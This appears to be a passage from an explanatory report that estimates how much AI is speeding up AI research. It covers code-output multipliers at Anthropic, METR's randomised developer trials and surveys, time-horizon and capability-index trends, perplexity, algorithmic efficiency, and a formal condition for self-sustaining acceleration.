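OpenAI also asked its researchers where the central ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the ideas and said AI had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the answers differed by team. Researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but the idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

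These are recollections from a small group, and people may remember their own contributions better than a machine's. But the agents' records are consistent with them. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by the phases in Epoch AI's task list and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Owen's interviews with researchers suggested that even a small share could matter a great deal.

### From code to researcher output

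In a July 2026 note, Kwa tries to estimate how much more research Anthropic's eightfold increase in code implies. He measures this as researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total output. An uplift of 2 means that AI helps as much as if researchers did everything, including thinking and writing, twice as fast.

Kwa starts with a standard production function that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

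research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If AI leaves other work unchanged and multiplies code by M, research output rises by a factor of M^β. Kwa sets β at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. With M at 8, uplift is 8^0.5 = √8 ≈ 2.83.

Uplift depends heavily on the choice of β, the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. If that share was a third, uplift would be the cube root of 8, or 2. If it was 70%, uplift would be 4.3.

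### Why substitution barely changes the result

Cobb–Douglas assumes that code and other work can partly stand in for each other, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one. A sceptic might object that they can't, since extra code is of little use to a team that lacks time to plan experiments and interpret results. Kwa therefore repeats the calculation with a more general formula:

research output = [β × (code)^ρ + (1 − β) × (other work)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

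People outside Anthropic know only that total code has risen eightfold, not how much more code an hour of work produces. So for each value of σ, Kwa calculates the hourly speed-up that would produce that rise, assuming researchers divide their time in the way that is best for research.

| σ | Code per hour of coding | Time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
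| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is 0.5, the two kinds of work are hard to substitute, and researchers respond to faster coding by cutting the share of their time they spend on it from 50% to 17%. To produce eight times the code in a third of the time, they must be coding about 23 times as fast. Their time for other work rises from 50% to 83%, or 1.66-fold. ρ is then −1, and the formula gives 1 / (0.5 / 8 + 0.5 / 1.66) ≈ 2.75.

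With σ = 2, researchers instead move most of their time into coding. That extra time accounts for part of the eightfold rise, so coding itself only has to be 4.8 times as fast. The shift in time raises uplift and the smaller speedup lowers it. These effects nearly cancel, and uplift is 2.91.

They cancel this well only because of a coincidence. Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of uplift is approximately

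β × (1 − β) × [−ln M + (ln M)² / 2] × (σ − 1)

The term in square brackets is zero when M = e² ≈ 7.39, and 8 happens to be very close to that. If code had risen 50-fold instead, every 0.1 added to σ would raise the estimated uplift by about 10%, so the result would depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured.

The calculation also appears to rule out a strict bottleneck. If every unit of research needed a fixed amount of work other than coding, researchers could at most double that work by giving up coding entirely. They could then use at most twice as much code, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. But this assumes that researchers write only code they can use. Someone convinced that other work is a strict bottleneck could instead conclude that most of the new code has little value.

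### Verbose and barely useful code

Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI writes more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task, though the comparison covered only ten people and much older models. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the central estimate of 1.83 gives about 4.4 times as much working code and reduces uplift to about 2.1.

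He doubts that wordier code explains more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and his impression is that newer models are not much wordier than their predecessors. If so, most of the later rise from 2.5 to 8 times the old level would be new code that adds functionality.

New code may work and still contribute little to research. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to write code they would not have written by hand, including a tool that maps a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistical analysis for a single sanity check. People may also spend more time coding than is good for their research because coding has become more fun.

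A related problem is that AI may speed up unimportant code more than important code. In another version of the model, Kwa assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code. If each kind of code took half of all coding time before AI, developers would now write low-stakes code about 23 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Uplift falls to 2.49 in that case, and to between 2.33 and 2.66 across the range he considers plausible.

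Kwa concludes that uplift from coding agents at Anthropic is probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. The uplift could be higher than his model implies, because he assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other half of the job. If AI made that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

His colleague Nate Rush finds a doubling of researcher output plausible, but thinks Kwa reads too much into one metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. That would put uplift at only √2.5 ≈ 1.6. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by having reviewers remove useless lines from samples of old and new code and compare what remains.

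### From researcher output to overall speed

Even an accurate estimate of researcher uplift would not tell us how fast AI research is moving, because research also needs compute. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of R&D = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, a 2.83-fold increase in researcher output speeds up the whole programme by only about 77% (2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.77), because researchers have no more compute to test their ideas on than before. AI would have to raise researcher output about 3.5-fold to double the overall speed.

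The next table applies the two formulas to the main disagreements about Anthropic's code, with half of researchers' time spent coding before AI.

| Assumption | Useful code | Researcher uplift | Speed of R&D at constant compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 times | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Same, and other work is 1.3 times as fast | 8 times | 3.22 | 1.90 |
| AI code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 times | 2.09 | 1.50 |
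| Rush's suggestion | 2.5 times | 1.58 | 1.29 |

The exponents are rough guesses, and the formula assumes that better-equipped researchers can partly make up for scarce compute. If they can't, the gains would be smaller in every row.

In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its progress by "well short of" a doubling, mostly by helping with engineering rather than research judgement. Kwa thinks this is compatible with his result, since the company was describing the speed of all its R&D. A speed-up of 1.77 is not obviously "well short" of 2, but timing explains part of the difference. In the first quarter of 2026, the last full quarter before the statement, code output was 5.8 times the old level. The same two formulas then give a speed-up of 1.62, or 1.37 if AI code is 1.83 times as wordy.

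Anthropic has not published how it reached its estimate, which has since risen. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company's recent progress on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. For the public version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

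These estimates of AI's contribution exclude the effect of buying more compute, which could easily be larger. Kwa assumes that compute triples every year, which by Greenblatt's rule would multiply the speed of R&D by 3^0.45 ≈ 1.6 annually without any help from AI. If compute grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would move about 5.1 times as fast, with AI contributing a factor of 2 and compute a factor of about 2.5.

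## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up technical staff

Kwa's estimate of uplift at Anthropic depends on how useful the extra code is. Comparing technical staff working with and without AI is more direct, but research has no standard unit of output. Counting successful results could include tidy ones that nobody uses and miss a month-long failed experiment that saves colleagues a year. The most careful trials instead measure how long people take to finish a task they described in advance, which is much easier.

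### How a randomised trial works

In a randomised trial of how much AI speeds up developers, they list their tasks and predict how long each will take, and then a coin flip decides whether they may use AI on each one. The trial compares different tasks because a developer can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. The assignment is random because developers who could choose would probably use AI where it works best, which would skew the comparison. With enough tasks, the two groups should be about equally hard, so AI should explain most of any difference in average time.

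Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, define the effect as

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

If tasks average three hours with AI and four without, the change is −25% and uplift is 4 / 3 ≈ 1.33.

Listing the tasks before the coin flip also settles what counts as output. Earlier field studies instead counted lines of code or completed changes and found gains of 14–51%, but such counts can overstate productivity, as Anthropic's counts do.

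### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker and colleagues ran their trial at METR between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

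Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger cuts, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The developers predicted reasonably well which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged the effect of AI. When they were allowed to use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work. Since the work took 19% longer with AI, that is about 24% more lines per hour actually worked, so a study that measured productivity by lines of code would have reported a gain.

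Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, which left AI less to add, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, the trial's one significant departure from the scientific ideal was that the developers knew when they were using AI. They also reported their own working times. But they believed AI was helping, so wishful reporting would more likely have hidden a slowdown than created one.

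The trial's result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, according to Anthropic, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. The trial still matters because it is rare evidence of how far people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

### Developers who would not work without AI

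METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In February 2026 METR reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.22, and took the 47 new recruits 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so neither result rules out zero effect.

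METR thinks both figures probably understate the gain. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI would halve the total time, from 80 hours to 40. But if the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%. Recruiting a thousand more developers who did the same would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the bias.

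METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept working without AI. It believes that higher expectations of AI mattered more. There were also problems after tasks were randomly assigned. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI, and others found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they had worked on something else while an agent was running.

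The size of the error is unknown. METR notes that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but a minority of tasks can account for most of the time saved, as in the example. The refusals don't measure uplift either, because people may like AI for reasons other than speed. Some developers in the first trial said work took less effort with AI, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much uplift had grown.

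### What technical staff report

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. They are also cheap enough to run inside AI companies. But respondents have to imagine their work without AI, and their answers depend heavily on the comparison in the question.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked about the value of their work in three ways: how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of them, without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of their work's value they would still have produced without AI. It separately asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI.

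| Survey | What the question compares | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 349 technical workers | Value of work with and without AI | 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question |
| METR, same people | Time for the same tasks with and without AI | 3 times |
| Anthropic, 130 research staff, March 2026 | Output with Claude Mythos Preview and with no AI, on projects they would have pursued anyway | About 4 times |
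| OpenAI, research staff, autumn 2026 | Agents for three months against a share of the team's headcount | 40% of headcount |
| OpenAI, research staff, autumn 2026 | Agents for three months against a share of the team's compute | 30% of compute |

Several things suggest that METR's figures are too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged their own speedup in 2025, gave lower answers than any other group. Seven respondents put their gain in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

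The respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its first trial. The survey respondents and the developers in the trial were different people doing different work, so both results could be right. But the developers also believed that AI had sped them up.

The developers' error in the trial gives a rough idea of how much to discount the later figures. They thought AI made them 1.25 times as fast (1 / 0.8), but it made them 0.84 times as fast (1 / 1.19), so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the speed-up in METR's survey from 3 to 2, and Anthropic's figure from 4 to 2.7. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same as people have gained experience and AI has improved. Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4.

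Anthropic's earlier surveys were much smaller, with fewer than 20 respondents. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and concluded that one such survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

More recent polls at Anthropic have produced far higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in October 2026, users of the company's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

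Greenblatt's rule of thumb implies that if all of Anthropic's researchers had become 12 times as productive, research at constant compute would have become 12^0.55 ≈ 3.9 times as fast. METR estimated that the company's actual progress was about twice as fast as before. Part of the gap may exist because not everybody used the best model and new tools take time to affect finished models, but it is large enough to make a true twelvefold uplift unlikely.

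### Tasks that only AI makes worthwhile

Even accurate reports of time saved would overstate the gain in value, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and making changes to code. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a code change takes five. With AI, a code change takes one hour and a document still takes one.

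If the value of a day's work is √(documents × code changes), each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other. The engineer then does best by spending four hours on each, before and after AI arrives. Daily output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the old day's work, without and with AI | 8 hours / 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
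| Value of a day's work, with and without AI | √(4 × 4) / √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| Time for the new day's work, without and with AI | 24 hours / 8 hours | 3 |

Timing the old tasks gives too low a figure because it leaves out the benefit of making more code changes now that each one takes less time. Timing the new tasks gives too high a figure because it assumes the engineer would otherwise have spent 20 hours making four code changes by hand, when before AI the engineer did not think that many were worth the time. Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living, since the answer depends on whether they price the old shopping basket or the new one.

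Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, use a model of how people divide their time to derive the general ranking:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The ranking holds if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time optimally. The developers in METR's first trial did not know this, and used AI even though it slowed them down. People may also spend time on AI tools now in the hope of benefiting later. In either case, the true gain in value can fall outside the two limits.

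The gap is widest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. A researcher might spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website for a project. Without AI, the website would have taken 120 hours and the whole week's work 36 + 120 = 156 hours, which implies a speed-up of 3.9. But if the website was worthless, the researcher would have produced about 10% less value that week than if they had skipped it.

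This probably explains part of the gap between the speed and value answers in METR's survey, and it may also affect Anthropic's median of 4. Anthropic's question asked only about projects that staff would have worked on "regardless", which should exclude such tasks, but METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they do now. The same problem arises when AI judges estimate how long existing code would have taken to write by hand. Epoch AI made such estimates and treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

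### What researchers would give up for their agents

People can say what they would trade for AI without estimating a speedup multiplier. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research organisation about such trades, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. The median respondent would give up 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute to keep frontier coding agents for three months.

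These answers imply a much smaller uplift than Anthropic's polls do. For a team of ten, the median answer means that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without. If agents multiply each person's work by u, then 6 × u = 10 and u is about 1.7. The answer about compute implies a u of about 1.3, because by Greenblatt's rule, agents make up for losing 30% of compute if u^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1.

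Neither calculation is a reliable estimate. People may want to keep colleagues for their expertise or companionship, and might think differently about a year than about three months. The questions were also about frontier agents, so some respondents may have assumed they could still use older ones. Their answers would then reflect only the advantage of the latest AI over older agents, whereas Anthropic's poll was about having no AI at all.

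Another OpenAI poll suggests a higher value. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the latest internal model than a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The choice was hypothetical, but it would make the model worth more to each of those researchers than an extra engineer, whereas the headcount answer implies that agents are worth only four colleagues to a team of six. Both results could hold if a new engineer contributes much less than an established colleague or needs a lot of supervision.

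METR's survey asked people how much of a month's salary they would personally give up to keep AI for that month. The median answer was 29%. METR regards this as weak evidence because employers receive most of the benefit when their staff get more done. The answers also varied widely, and some people offered more than their estimated salary.

### Better trials

Organisers can stop participants from holding back tasks by choosing the tasks themselves. METR is considering trials in which everybody gets a fixed task, with or without AI. Each task needs people who have not seen it before, because someone who has already solved it by hand will be faster the second time even without AI. Organisers can reuse the same tasks for years if they recruit new participants and keep the solutions out of the models' training data. But a fixed set gradually becomes less like people's real work, and it can't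 show whether AI helps them choose better tasks.

Randomising whole projects would capture more of that. A team would do one project with AI and the next without, planning each as it liked, and independent reviewers would grade the results without knowing which project used AI. The measured time would include planning, review and dead ends. Cadillac tasks would count only if they improved the result.

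However, few organisations could run enough projects. METR's first trial, with 246 tasks, estimated the effect to within a factor of about 1.17 in either direction. With 25 projects and the same amount of random variation, the margin would be a factor of about 1.6, small enough to detect a doubling of speed but not a 20% gain. METR has also considered assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, but expects this to deter even more of the developers who rely on AI.

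Trials that compare successive models don't require anyone to work without AI. Half of the participants use the current model and the other half use its predecessor, on the same tasks. METR's small pilot used this design to compare Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 and found a 1.8-fold speed-up. Organisers can multiply the results across generations. If one model makes people 1.3 times as fast as its predecessor did, and the next makes them 1.4 times as fast again, the combined speed-up is 1.82-fold.

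Multiplying the gains also multiplies their errors, and the series measures only the change in uplift since its first model. AI companies train new models heavily on work that is easy to specify and check, so a trial made up of such tasks would overstate the improvement in research as a whole.

To improve surveys, METR suggests asking managers, who decide whether AI is worth its cost, and returning to the same respondents later. Respondents to its 2026 survey expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, a forecast METR could compare with what they report then. It also proposes taking AI away from some randomly chosen participants for a month to make questions about trade-offs more realistic.

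## Whether AI progress itself is speeding up

Merged code, agent hours and time savings describe how AI researchers work, but the goal of that work is better models. OpenAI therefore treats improvements in model capabilities as the last stage of research, after its inputs and its process. Output should speed up in AI research before other fields, because AI researchers get the newest models first and can test most of their ideas on a computer.

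Ability has no natural unit, so researchers have built several yardsticks for it. These disagree about when progress sped up.

### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR measures it mainly on software tasks. It times human experts on the tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human times. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

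*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's results for five of the models below. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
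| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours |

METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, or about six and a half months, though this is usually quoted as seven. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 131 days, or 4.3 months. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by 3.6 a year and the faster one by 6.9.

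The faster rate comes from a larger set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026. METR did not retest the earliest models on these tasks, so it cannot compare the old and new growth rates directly. When it combined old scores for early models with new scores for later ones, the overall doubling time was still 196 days, and the points fitted a straight line slightly less well. These results are only weak evidence of a speed-up.

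The tests are also running out of hard tasks. METR can find the 50% point only if a model fails often enough, and METR (2026) reported in February that even the larger set was nearly saturated. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Anthropic released that model 73 days after Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.6's true horizon is 12 hours, horizons doubled every 55 days between the two releases. A true horizon of 5 hours would mean almost no growth, while 66 hours would mean a doubling every 19 days. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 may be a statistical artefact. Mythos Preview is already at the upper edge of what METR can measure.

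Measured progress also depends on the success rate METR chooses. At 80% instead of 50%, Opus 4.5's time horizon drops to 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so the stricter measure shows little progress from that release.

The trend also looks slower in real work. Naam finds that between June and October 2026, the 80% horizon of OpenAI's agents on the company's own research tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Some of those extrapolations derive horizons for newer models from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they are not independent evidence of what the index shows.

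### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that models often reach top scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around the resulting shortage of hard tasks by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model, choosing the values that best reproduce the actual scores. Results on newer tests still distinguish models that max out older ones. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

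Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The best models without this ability had gained 6 points a year. The index therefore shows one clear speed-up, more than two years ago, and a steady rate since.

A second speed-up in 2026 should have lifted new models above that line. On 1 September the line stood at about 165, but the best public score was still 162.5, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June. That shortfall is within the normal scatter, so it does not show a slowdown either.

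OpenAI reports faster progress, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. But OpenAI uses its own version of the index and acknowledges that its models score higher on it than on the original. It also starts counting almost a year later than Epoch AI.

The difference between 14 and 16.4 is too small to establish a speed-up, because the choice of end point alone can produce a gap this large. On Epoch AI's scores, OpenAI's models gained 16.5 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April 2026, but only 12 a year between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. Each of these recent scores could also be off by about three points, or more than two months of progress.

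### Unreleased models at Anthropic

Better evidence of a recent acceleration comes from METR's review of Anthropic, which used results from unreleased models and put the company's progress at about twice its earlier pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025 and that METR thinks the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The factor was 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

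Anthropic had published a lower estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but describes that figure as very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, an 80% share means AI would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

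The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow. Based on Epoch AI's public trends, that period includes about six months at the old rate of 6 points a year, which lowers its average to about 11.5. Progress that continued at the newer rate of 14 points a year would therefore look like a speed-up of more than 20%. This could explain part of METR's result, but it could hardly explain a doubling.

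### Perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity as a common yardstick for AI companies. It measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it did not see in training, and lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures for the logarithm of perplexity, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for an upgraded model that began to solve long-standing problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the newer model's to a choice among about 2.1.

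The speed-up appears much later in perplexity scores than on the ECI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. On the ECI, GPT-5.2 is 27 points above GPT-4. Perplexity doesn't capture most of that gain because it measures only pretraining, while reasoning ability comes largely from later stages.

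OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. METR attributes more of the progress at Anthropic to AI. Both accounts could be right, because they concern different companies and different measures.

Companies' scores are hard to compare because they depend on the test text and on how each model divides text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thinks using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training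 in which models learn by trial and error.

### Algorithmic efficiency

A company can improve its scores on any of these measures by training a bigger model with the same methods. Algorithmic efficiency is meant to isolate the gains from better methods. If it triples, a company can reach the same ability with a third of the training compute.

Cunningham and colleagues collect widely varying estimates of how fast training efficiency is growing. A 2024 study found that efficiency in pretraining tripled every year. For all stages of training together, one later estimate is 3.5-fold a year and another, from February 2026, is tenfold. Much of the difference might come from improvements made after pretraining. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that these improvements were worth a further threefold a year, which multiplied by the threefold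 gain in pretraining gives ninefold.

Researchers usually calculate algorithmic efficiency as a residual, as economists do with TFP. They estimate how much of the rise in ability came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods. Suppose a year's progress was worth a 12-fold increase in compute. Efficiency tripled if compute actually grew fourfold, but it grew sixfold if compute only doubled. Companies have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024. Even for 2022–2024, the central estimate of about 4.5-fold annual growth in training compute has a 90% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold.

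Tracking how long it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance avoids this guesswork. Training a model as good as GPT-2 was 700 times faster in 2026 than in 2019, when GPT-2 was released, which works out to about 2.5 times faster each year. Volunteers in the public training competition that produced the Muon method have made their small model train 33 times as fast since May 2024, a quicker pace than the long-run average for GPT-2.

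METR also used the competition to test how much AI agents add. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, people needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve an already heavily optimised record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when checked, GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At best, agents were cheaper than people up to a budget of $3,300. By mid-2026, agents had begun to improve algorithms, but they quickly stopped finding further improvements.

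Efficiency also depends on scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods improve 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

ability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If both are 10, ability is 100. In the extreme case, raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 leaves ability at 100, because there is too little compute to exploit the better methods. Under the usual assumption that ability depends on A × T, it would rise to 10,000. If reality is closer to the extreme case, an AI system that discovered excellent algorithms would still need more computers to benefit from them.

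The cost of running a finished model has fallen faster than most estimates of training efficiency suggest. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, or more than 80-fold a year. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce these costs, and matching an old score more cheaply is easier than setting a new record.

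### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would become self-sustaining, with staff and compute held constant. The idea production function, with research effort R in place of research labour, gives

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = R^λ / A^β

Research effort includes researchers, AI agents and the compute for experiments. Suppose efficiency, A, rises by 1%. This has two opposite effects on the growth rate:

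- Further improvements become harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%.
- AI ability rises by c%. If each 1% of ability adds e% to research effort, effort rises by e × c%, which raises the growth rate by λ × e × c%.

Growth speeds up if the second effect is larger, so that λ × e × c > β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition

(λ / β) × e × c > 1

AI progress speeds up on its own only if three quantities multiply to more than 1: the return to research (λ / β), the response of research effort to AI ability (e) and the response of ability to algorithmic efficiency (c). A product of exactly 1 gives steady exponential growth. If the return is 1, e is 0.1 and c is 5, the product is 0.5. Each improvement then makes the next one harder by more than AI can offset, so progress slows unless people add staff or compute.

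The three values can change, so the product might exceed 1 only during a growth spurt.

### Working the calibration

The return to research comes from past growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate, R^λ and A^β must be growing equally fast, so λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of efficiency. Rearranging gives

return to research = growth of efficiency / growth of effort

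Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort each triple every year. The return is the ratio of their logarithmic growth rates, so it is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

For the response of ability to efficiency, they look at how the ECI rises with training compute. Multiplying compute by e, or about 2.7, adds roughly 6.5 points, so a doubling adds about 4.5. They assume that a better algorithm helps exactly as much as the equivalent amount of extra compute and set c at 6.5. (They define ability as e to the power of the ECI, so one point counts as one unit of growth. A different unit would change e and c but not their product.)

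The condition becomes

1 × e × 6.5 > 1, or e > 0.15

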